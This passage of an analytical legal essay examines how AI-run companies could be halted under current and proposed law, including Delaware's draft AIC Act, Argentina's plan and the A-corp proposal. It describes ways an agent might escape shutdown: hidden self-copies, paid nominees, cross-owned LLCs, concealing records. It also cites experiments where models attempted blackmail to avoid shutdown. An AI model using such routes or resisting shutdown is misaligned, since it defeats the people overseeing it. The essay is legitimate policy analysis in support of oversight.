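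I would not expect the argument to succeed often, because it covers too much.

A fund that buys whatever its trading algorithm selects does not make the algorithm a legal person, and Utah's statute provides no test for distinguishing that fund from Larkfield. If a judge accepted the argument and struck out the clause, Larkfield's servers would keep running even though the company would have no lawful way to make decisions.

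North Dakota's law does even less. *House Bill No. 1361* amends the general definition of "person" to exclude artificial intelligence, while keeping organisations, which include LLCs. Larkfield was already a person and its software was not, so the law changes neither's status. Liebman notes that the bill began as an outright ban. That version listed corporations beside AI among the things that could not have personhood, though a separate section protected corporations' existing status.

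Missouri's *HB 721* repeats Utah's list and so has the same gap. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, addresses the problem more directly. It would bar an AI system from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. (Ohio was not among the four states in the Effective Altruism Forum's count of bills that had passed.) But Larkfield's agreement gives the system none of these titles. It only commits the company to follow the system's outputs, and a founder worried about a broad reading of the bill could appoint Tom as manager.

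A ban on AI personhood does not cover an ordinary company run by software. Hoel points out that an AI running a company in effect inherits the company's rights, whatever the AI's own legal status. The bans still help someone who wants to halt a system, because they prevent the software from acquiring its own right to continue existing. A judge then has only the company's rights to weigh.

### Naming the beneficial owner

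A state may have little information about the companies it registers. LoPucki's test corporation, BA 230, has no directors, although Delaware normally requires a corporation's annual tax report to name at least one. LoPucki completed the 2016 report online without naming anybody. Delaware accepted the payment, and in August 2017 its website still showed the company in good standing.

International standards require firms that form companies for customers to collect proof of identity. LoPucki reports a test by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier trial, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. One of the five largest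 American banks then opened an online account for it based on a scanned driver's licence with an old address. The trial suggests that much of the process did not require anyone to appear in person, though American banks have had stricter rules since 2018.

In 2018 LoPucki thought compulsory disclosure was unrealistic in the United States, and cited an estimate that one bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing. But Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From 2024, most small companies had to give the Treasury the name, birth date, address and identity document of each human who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. The Treasury's guidance assumed that every company would have at least one such human, so Larkfield would have had to lie or leave the form incomplete.

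In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. These made up nearly all of the roughly 32 million companies it had expected to report. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report, but they need not name American owners. A Larkfield formed in Delaware therefore does not have to report, though one formed in the Cayman Islands would if it registered to do business in Iowa.

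The United Kingdom has kept a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence over it. Since November 2025 the registrar, Companies House, has been phasing in identity checks for directors and these controllers, which makes it much harder to list a person who doesn't exist. But a company may declare that it has no such controller, because many honest companies have widely scattered owners. A subsidiary of Larkfield and Marlow could make that declaration truthfully. It would still need a human director, but Tom could take the post and pass the identity check with a genuine passport.

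The British register is the better model because officials check the names and anybody can read them. A verified name might save the farmers the two or three weeks that a judge would otherwise wait for Larkfield to respond, but it would not show whether Tom can stop the software.

### No blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants in lawsuits from blaming an AI for acting on its own, but it doesn't address company structure. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would fail in California. The law covers Larkfield, which uses the forecasting system, and Hollin, which developed it. It may also cover Maria, who put the system to work.

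It removes a defence without creating a new claim. The farmers would still have to prove that Hollin or Maria was at fault and that the fault caused their losses. Either defendant could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a forecasting system using frost warnings to move crop prices. If Maria left five years before the first false warning, she might well win. *How to Count AIs* would apply a similar principle to the human-owned companies it proposes. Somebody who negligently or intentionally created a harmful AI could not use the company as a defence.

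The prospect of a damages award may affect what people do beforehand, though the award itself does not stop a running process. Maria is less likely to walk away from a running system if she could lose her house over it. The effect on Hollin could be more important, because a developer that expects to pay for its customers' misuse has a reason to keep the model on its own servers, where it can cut a customer off in seconds, instead of handing over the weights.

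In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca argues that when many AI entities run on one model, the developer's incentive matters most, and that this incentive is weak because the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. Hoel and Aguirre would shift more of the liability to developers whose agents are opaque. Greater developer liability would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

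### Paying somebody to be responsible

An AI could get around a rule that requires every company to name an accountable human by paying someone to take the role. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting such payments.

Personal liability would raise the price of hiring a nominee. Suppose Tom charges $500 a year for each company, and a new law makes him liable for up to $500,000 of the harm a company does. If one company in a hundred does that much harm in a year, each post costs him $5,000 a year on average, so he will not do it for $500. A nominee with 4,000 posts could expect about 40 such claims a year. Liability would therefore destroy the bulk trade in nominees, but Larkfield has $400,000 and could offer Tom $20,000 a year. Tom may also own so little that a $500,000 judgment doesn't frighten him, though the threat of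 jail probably would.

American criminal law already holds some corporate officers responsible for violations they had the authority to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national food chain over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He did not run the warehouse, but he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He was fined $250. The Court allowed officers to argue that they were powerless to prevent a violation, and the human officer of an AI-run company could truthfully argue this if he had no power to stop the software. A law on AI-run companies would have to close this gap, perhaps by making it an offence to accept the post without that power.

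Officials could then test for that power. A regulator might call Tom without warning and give him an hour to halt the forecasting system, and the hosting firm would confirm that it had stopped. To pass, Tom would need to know where the servers were and have either the password or a standing arrangement with the host. The law could also keep him in his post until a successor passed the same test, so that the software could not dismiss him when a shutdown order arrived.

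If Tom can pass the drill, it matters much less that he is a paid nominee. The judge needs him only to obey one order, not to understand weather forecasting or approve the company's prices, and he has little reason to risk jail by refusing. But the drill covers only the copies the regulator knows about. Tom could stop the declared process in ten minutes while an undeclared copy kept running at another host.

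Limits on how many companies one person may answer for would work best against large groups of companies. India, for instance, lets one person be a director of at most twenty companies. Under that limit, Larkfield and 99 sister companies would need at least five nominees, any of whom might talk to the police. The limit wouldn't stop Larkfield if it operated alone, and it depends on verified identities, since otherwise Tom could register under several names.

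*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* suggests another approach.

 

This 2026 proposal for checking the identity of people, companies and machines would keep a company dormant if no human stood at the end of its chain of control, whether the chain was made up of shell companies or software. If banks and hosting firms followed the scheme, Larkfield would have to identify a human controller before it could buy computing power, so the farmers would not have to look for one afterwards. A nominee would satisfy this scheme too, unless it included a check like the telephone test.

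### Bayern's escrow agent and LoPucki's four changes

Bayern doubts that these reforms would prevent much harm. The American Law Institute (ALI) summarises his book *Autonomous Organizations* as arguing that companies without people are less frightening than they sound and would allow useful new interactions between software and the law. One example is an automated escrow agent, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The buyer and seller may prefer a program because no human can take a bribe or disappear with the money.

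Requiring a human with full control over the escrow company would bring that risk back. A human who could only stop the program would be much less of a risk, because she could delay a payment but not take it, and a court could order her to let it through. Bayern's example is therefore a good objection to Hoel and Aguirre's demand for real control, but a weak objection to requiring only that someone be able to halt the system.

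Bayern also holds that preventing autonomous companies altogether would take a fundamental overhaul of business law. This is consistent with the remark that legislatures can easily amend their LLC acts if that remark is only about zero-member LLCs. A legislature can abolish those with one amendment, but software can still get much the same control through cross-ownership, nominees or a thousand members who never agree. Each of these methods relies on a different and generally useful part of company law.

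LoPucki also thinks piecemeal amendments would fail, and is more pessimistic. *Algorithmic Entities* lists four necessary changes. Governments would have to regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them. They would also have to prohibit algorithms from controlling companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and trace international payments automatically in real time, which would require changes to treaties. LoPucki doubts that all this can happen in time, because thousands of company laws are involved and some governments earn fees from lax ones. *Human Indignity* agrees that excluding AIs from company law may be desirable but is unlikely, since so many jurisdictions would have to act.

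LoPucki adds that the US Constitution may protect the present system. It bars states from obstructing interstate commerce, and Delaware's highest court has held that it requires the internal affairs doctrine. AI-controlled companies could also rely on *Citizens United* to spend money anonymously on political campaigns against reform.

These doubts are strongest when a state tries to rewrite the internal rules of another state's companies, and weaker when it regulates what a company may sell locally. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states, because the ban treated Californian and outside producers alike. Iowa could try something similar by requiring every seller of automated forecasts, local or not, to name a human who can stop the system.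 A company might call this an attempt to regulate its internal affairs, but Iowa could reply that the rule leaves the company's members and managers alone.

LoPucki's first change, direct regulation of the AI, does not depend on company law. Regulators could require hosting firms to run powerful systems only for customers who have named someone able to shut those systems down. This rule would cover Larkfield and Marlow, and also Peter, the sympathiser who pays for the servers with his own card. Moving Larkfield's registration to the Cayman Islands would not avoid the rule, but moving the servers to a country without it might.

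## Reforms that admit AI-run companies on conditions

Hoel and Aguirre want to keep companies without an accountable human out of the economy, but John Nay, chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, wants to give AI-run companies a legal form of their own. In 2023 Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais published an essay in *Science* called *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*. Its premise, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, was that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. An AI agent is software that takes actions towards a goal without routine supervision. Bayern sees little to worry about in much the same premise, while LoPucki finds it alarming. Nay concludes that lawmakers should design a better type of company for AI agents to use.

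Nay and co-author Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that an AI agent can already do business without a company, from an anonymous server, and that anyone it harms then has nobody to sue. A company gives the victim a name, an address and some money to claim. They expect a ban to fail, because the activity would move offshore, "beyond the reach of any court".

This argument is good if the alternative is an anonymous program paying its bills in bitcoin, but weaker if the alternative is Maria running the forecasting system in her own name, since the farmers could then sue her and a judge could order her to stop it. So recognising AI-run companies makes an AI easier to halt only if recognition attracts software that would otherwise be hard to trace and the conditions require somebody who can switch the software off.

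### Delaware's draft

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reports that it formed a subcommittee to work on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance after the legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7. In a regulatory sandbox, businesses try something new under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission early on that an AI probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's procedures involve "human touches". This is compatible with Nay's premise, since in Bayern's construction a human forms the company and then leaves.

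The subcommittee's work led to a draft bill dated June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). One chapter sets up the sandbox, and another creates the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent manages the AIC, which has exactly one member and may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When a Spotlight Delaware reporter asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could therefore run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not think any company would do it.

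Suppose Maria wants to run the forecasting business this way. The applicant to the sandbox must be an entity organised in Delaware, so she applies through Marlow LLC, which she now owns. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice, decides whether to admit Marlow. If it does, Marlow forms Larkfield AIC, becomes its member and has up to 24 months to complete the test.

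Marlow's application must explain the risks the forecasts pose to customers and the public, and describe Marlow's emergency measures for promptly stopping anything the agent does without authority. Marlow must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend it. Ordinary LLC law has no similar requirements. The oath comes close to the condition that matters most for shutting the agent down, but the draft does not require Marlow to prove its ability by stopping the agent.

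The draft also changes several rules that make a zero-member LLC hard to deal with:

| | Zero-member LLC | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside can receive an order to stop the AI? | Nobody | The member, through a human representative |
| What happens when the last member leaves? | A grace period begins, which the agreement may be able to extend | The company dissolves at once, whatever the agreement provides |
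| Who outside can ask a court to dissolve it? | The attorney general, for abuse of its powers | A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general, for cause |
| Who can start a lawsuit in its name? | Whoever the agreement empowers, through a lawyer | Only the member |
| What happens if the AI stops? | Nobody inside can act unless the agreement names a replacement | The member runs the business and must appoint a new agent within 30 days |
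| How much cash must it hold? | No minimum | A minimum set by the Secretary of State |

Under the draft, an AIC can sue in its own name, but only the member may start and maintain the case. If a hosting firm switched off Larkfield's servers, the agent could not sue the firm unless Marlow agreed. Public descriptions of the bill suggest that the agent has more power to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an agent could file and defend lawsuits. The draft does not reserve the defence of lawsuits to the member in the same way, so the agent could perhaps still hire a lawyer to oppose an order against Larkfield.

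### From a complaint to a stopped process

Suppose the agent begins to issue false frost warnings, and a customer complains to the Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she appoints. Before dealing with any customer, Larkfield had to explain how to make such a complaint and disclose Marlow's name and contact details. The Administrator may suspend Marlow immediately and order Larkfield dissolved, without asking a judge. The Administrator already has the name of a human contact at Marlow, which has sworn that it can terminate the agent, so the agent could be stopped within the hour.

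That would be faster than the emergency court order described above. The Administrator could also act earlier, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that somebody "is about to engage" in unlawful or harmful conduct. Under ordinary law, it is difficult to halt a system that researchers distrust but that has not yet done anything wrong, because a judge may have nothing to enforce. The draft would largely remove that difficulty. Marlow could appeal to the committee, but the draft allows no further appeal to a court. Federal due process would probably still entitle Marlow to some kind of hearing, which could come after the halt.

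The wording has two faults that would matter on that Monday. The first is that the Administrator's grounds concern what the "sandbox participant" has done. The participant is Marlow, but the agent that issued the warnings works for Larkfield, so a lawyer could argue that Marlow did nothing. The drafters presumably meant to cover the AIC's conduct too, since two of the grounds refer to activity outside the AIC's purpose or the approved application. A few extra words would make that clear.

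The draft's other fault, which is harder to fix in a few words, is that it gives the Administrator no express power to order the agent switched off. She can suspend the test and order the company dissolved, but a dissolved AIC may go on operating "for a reasonable time necessary to maximize the value" of its assets. Marlow, which conducts the winding up, could claim that this includes running the forecasting system until it finds a buyer. The committee could close the gap through its rules or its conditions for Marlow, for example by requiring Marlow to stop the agent within an hour of any suspension and leave it off until the Administrator agrees to a restart.

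If a dispute reaches the Court of Chancery, the judge has more choice. A creditor, such as a farming company that Larkfield owes a refund, can ask for dissolution on the ground that Larkfield's activities are unlawful. The judge may instead order another remedy, such as stopping the agent and preserving its files.

This Larkfield would also be easier to prosecute than the original. The draft presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know whatever the agent can derive from its training. The agent must keep a signed record of every action. Larkfield's lawyer might rebut these presumptions, but a prosecutor would not have to persuade a criminal court that software can intend anything.

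### The member disappears

Under the draft, an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. If Maria herself had been Larkfield's member, Larkfield would dissolve on the day she died. But its member is Marlow, an ordinary Delaware LLC that survives her and has its own grace period for finding a new member. The effect of the draft's rule therefore depends on the LLC law that governs Marlow. If a court accepted a grace period of five hundred years for Marlow, Larkfield would not lose its member during that time.

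Bankruptcy works better, because a member that becomes bankrupt immediately ceases to be a member. If Larkfield's member in the sandbox had been Hollin, the developer, Hollin's bankruptcy would have dissolved Larkfield, whereas an ordinary LLC with its own money and its own copy of the model could have carried on for years.

Dissolution would still leave the agent running. Officials may not learn that the member has gone, and the draft says the last member's legal representative "may" wind up the company but does not require it. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver for cause, but somebody has to bring the case. The agent also has a bank account, and the draft's capital rule ensures that there is money in it. The minimum protects people with claims against Larkfield, but the agent can spend the same money on computing power until somebody freezes the account, so a larger minimum would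 let an abandoned agent run for longer.

The hosting firm would at least be in a stronger position, because only a member can start a lawsuit for an AIC. The firm could cut off an AIC with no members at little risk of being sued, except perhaps by a receiver, who would probably welcome the cutoff.

### The agent has copied itself

The draft has no provision on copies. Marlow swears that it can terminate its "AI agent", which the draft defines as a software system, but the definition doesn't specify whether a second copy at another host is the same system. If the agent had copied itself during the first month, Marlow could stop the process it knew about and truthfully report that it had complied.

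The record-keeping rules could help find the copy. The records include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. Marlow must keep them for two years after the test, and the Administrator can inspect them on request. A payment to an unfamiliar hosting firm or a very large outgoing file would be worth investigating. But an agent that wanted to hide a copy would have a strong reason to keep it out of the records, and the Administrator would need to inspect them before the copy found another way to pay its bills.

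Preventing the copy would be more reliable. The application must explain how Marlow will secure customers' and third parties' data, but need not explain how Marlow will secure the model's weights. The committee could admit only agents whose weights stay on servers controlled by a developer or hosting firm, with no way for the agent to export them. Marlow's sworn claim to be able to terminate the agent would then be much more credible. An agent built on published weights would still be a problem, because it could download the model again and would need to save only its notes.

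A hidden copy gains little from Larkfield once the company has closed and its accounts are frozen. But it could find a sympathiser to form an ordinary LLC for it, and the draft does not restrict ordinary LLCs.

### The member is an LLC with no human in control

An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, so two AICs cannot own each other. But the draft allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and it does not require a human to own or control that entity. A zero-member LLC run by software could therefore qualify as the member, and so could one of two LLCs that own each other.

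During the sandbox the rule is even odder, because only an entity, not an individual, can apply. A company with nobody in it could apply, even though Maria could not be admitted in her own name.

The committee would probably notice, and it can refuse any applicant. Applicants must give it the name of an individual as a point of contact and the legal history of their key personnel. The AIC must also give its registered agent the contact details of a human "member representative". But Tom, the retired accountant, could be both the point of contact and the representative. The draft does not require the representative to know how to stop the agent, and if software controls the member, it could replace Tom. The member must swear that it can terminate the agent, but it could then do so only if the software terminated itself.

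A short amendment would deal with this case by requiring the member's chain of ownership to end in a human, who would swear that they can personally terminate the agent and demonstrate this to an inspector. The rest of the draft would then work much better, since nearly all its protections assume that the member is somebody who can act.

The committee's screening may also be temporary. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC Act permanent if the trial goes well. The oath, the emergency measures and the Administrator's power to suspend are in the sandbox chapter. If legislators made only the company chapter permanent, an AIC would still need a member and a human representative. But officials would have to go to court to close it, and nobody would have to swear that they could stop the agent.

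### The liability shield and the letter from Congress

Most published criticism of the draft is about money. If the AIC has adequate capital, the member is not liable for what the AIC does merely because it owns the AIC. The member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

Critics disagree about whether this shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and lacked a developed justification (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Jenkins (2026), a corporate lawyer writing in *Alternative Entities*, wonders why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also reports that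 the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection.

The text is consistent with Lipton's doubt. The shield blocks claims that treat the AIC as the member's instrument or agent, but the member can still be liable under other law for its own conduct. A farmer could argue that Marlow was careless in choosing or monitoring the agent. If that argument works, Marlow has a strong reason to monitor the agent and stop it early. It also has less reason to enter the sandbox, since a cautious business could use an ordinary LLC and avoid the inspections.

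The exception for business outside the stated purpose is the part of the shield most useful for stopping an AI. If Larkfield's stated purpose is to sell weather forecasts but its records show bets on crop prices, Marlow should know that something is wrong. It can then stop the agent or risk losing its protection. The draft sensibly calls for a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose, because a vague one would weaken Marlow's incentive to act.

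James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on October 26, 2026. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. In a news release reproduced by Targeted News Service, Comer also raised concerns about a lack of transparency. Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

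Industry involvement in the proposal raises questions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez state that Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and they invite AI companies to help. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies and would appoint two of its voting members. She has also told the commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's income. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. LoPucki worries about this revenue incentive, and the state would also be responsible for suspending the companies that pay it. The attorney general's seat on the committee and separate right to go to court are partial safeguards.

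Quinn raises a related problem with the draft, which exempts from Delaware's public records law much of what companies submit to the regulators. Confidentiality might encourage applicants to be candid about their emergency measures, but it would keep outside engineers from checking whether those measures would work.

Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

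### Argentina's promoter and representative

President Javier Milei proposed Argentina's non-human corporation in June 2026, the same month as Delaware's draft. The corporation needs no human shareholders, but Stanciuc describes two humans it must have: a representative who signs for it and a promoter with unlimited liability at formation.

Delaware's plan protects the member from most liability but subjects the company to supervision while it operates, whereas Argentina's exposes the promoter to ruinous liability at the start. If Maria were the promoter, she would have good reason to test the forecasting system before launching it and perhaps to keep an off switch. But her liability might not cover a false frost warning issued five years later, and by then she could have given the passwords away.

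The representative is more useful for a late shutdown, but authority to sign documents does not give that person access to a server. Argentina would need something like Delaware's oath to tie the authority to the access. Delaware could adopt Argentina's promoter requirement, because a human with unlimited liability would be much less willing than Tom to stand in for software.

Markovic cites the Argentine plan and Delaware's as examples of what Hoel and Aguirre warn about, companies "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". The bill would not address their worry about copying, because attaching one promoter or representative to each company does not restrict copies of the AI outside that company. In December 2026 Markovic still described the Argentine plan as a proposal.

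### The A-corp

Delaware's draft does not specify which copies of an AI count as the company's agent. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is mainly about that question. It opens with a scenario set in 2030, in which a household asks an AI to improve its slow internet connection. The AI creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, some of which recruit further services. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the household because its network has been using a defence contractor's. One of the AIs approved this, but nobody can establish which, and several of the others no longer exist.

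The law has two separate problems. The first, which the article calls thin identity, is connecting each act to a human who might be responsible. The second, which it calls thick identity, is telling the AIs apart as actors with goals of their own, so that the penalty falls on the one that misbehaved.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp has a unique digital certificate, and anything done in the company's name without it has no legal effect. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. It might let one spend up to $500 on weather data and another sign contracts with customers. Any certified act can be traced to the human owner, which solves the problem of thin identity.

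Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the AIs' need for resources. An AI needs money and energy to pursue any goal, and it needs computing power to run at all. The article calls this the resource constraint thesis. If A-corps hold these resources, an AI manager has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since an AI with other goals might spend the money on its own projects or commit a crime for which the A-corp would pay. Managers will make mistakes, but A-corps that make too many will run out of money and close. Over time, the surviving companies should be those whose AIs work together towards fairly consistent goals. A court could then deter such a company with damages, even if obeying the law was not a goal of any of its AIs.

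This handles copies better than the AIC does. Suppose the forecasting system ran as an A-corp and left a copy at another host. Without the certificate, the copy could not lawfully spend the company's money or sign a contract in its name. If a court could revoke the certificate, doing so would remove those powers from every copy at once, including copies nobody had found. The copies would not stop running, but they would need another way to pay for hosting.

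The thesis is much less convincing for AIs that get resources elsewhere. A copy with its own cryptocurrency, or with a sympathiser like Peter who pays its bills, need not keep an A-corp in good order. The article accepts that voluntary adoption would not be enough and considers legal mandates. Selection may also be slow. An A-corp with $400,000 from its founder and few costs could be badly organised for years before running out of money, and the recent trials suggest that an AI can preserve its capital by doing very little.

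A more serious difficulty is that an AI that fines can deter also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Fines deter it because it plans to use its resources later, and it can achieve nothing while it is off. *How to Count AIs* itself cites experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown should make such an AI behave well while it still expects to avoid one, but once it is sure that the order is coming, a further fine adds little. An A-corp may therefore be easier to deter than an anonymous program but no easier to stop, so its human owner should keep a way to stop it that does not depend on the AI manager.

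### Rights for AIs and the power to halt them

Salib and Goldstein had already argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that certain rights would make AIs less dangerous to humans. Their argument uses game theory to analyze humans and highly capable AIs that have different goals, and it does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. Markovic notes that Hoel and Aguirre cite Salib and Goldstein as opponents.

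Suppose the humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can either leave the other alone or attack. The humans attack by shutting the AI down permanently, and the AI attacks by taking power away from the humans. With made-up numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

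Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AIs the basic private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs. Humans and AIs could then trade in small, repeated transactions. If each year of trade is worth 2 to each side, two years of peace are worth 7, which is more than the 5 from an attack that ends the trade. Each side then does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so in this example the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed would do little by itself, which fits this example because that right alone would give neither side any trade to lose.

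Companies already have these rights, so an AI could get them by controlling a company, without new legislation on AI personhood. Whether the argument for these rights supports or weakens the power to halt an AI depends on the kind of halt. If officials could shut the AI down whenever they liked, it might expect only one more year of trade. Peace would then be worth 5, no better than attacking. A power to halt only after misconduct fits the argument well, because an agreement is more likely to last if breaking it is penalised. A reversible halt that preserved the AI's files and property would also leave it with something to gain from waiting.

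But the most valuable halts may be those ordered on suspicion, before an AI has done anything a court would punish. Delaware's Administrator could order such a halt, and an AI that reasons as Salib and Goldstein expect would see less value in cooperating because the Administrator has that power. An official who gave up the power to reassure the AI would be relying on trade alone to keep it peaceful.

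That reliance becomes riskier as the AI acquires more resources. If years of trade gave it enough servers and allies to raise its gain from a successful attack from 5 to 15, it would prefer peace only if it expected more than six further years of trade. Customers and lenders who profit from an AI's business would lose money if officials stopped it, so some would oppose a halt. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this is part of how trade restrains humans. But in a real emergency, the people best placed to report a dangerous system could have a financial reason to keep quiet.

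None of this is a reason not to stop present-day systems, which cannot bargain with governments. Delaware's draft would also give them very little of what the argument requires. The AIC owns its property and makes contracts, but only its member can sue to enforce them, and the member can take out the profits, replace the agent or dissolve the company. An AI that understood those terms would have no secure gains from trade to protect. A zero-member LLC offers much more security because it has no owner who can take the property away, but it therefore also lacks the person who could order a halt.
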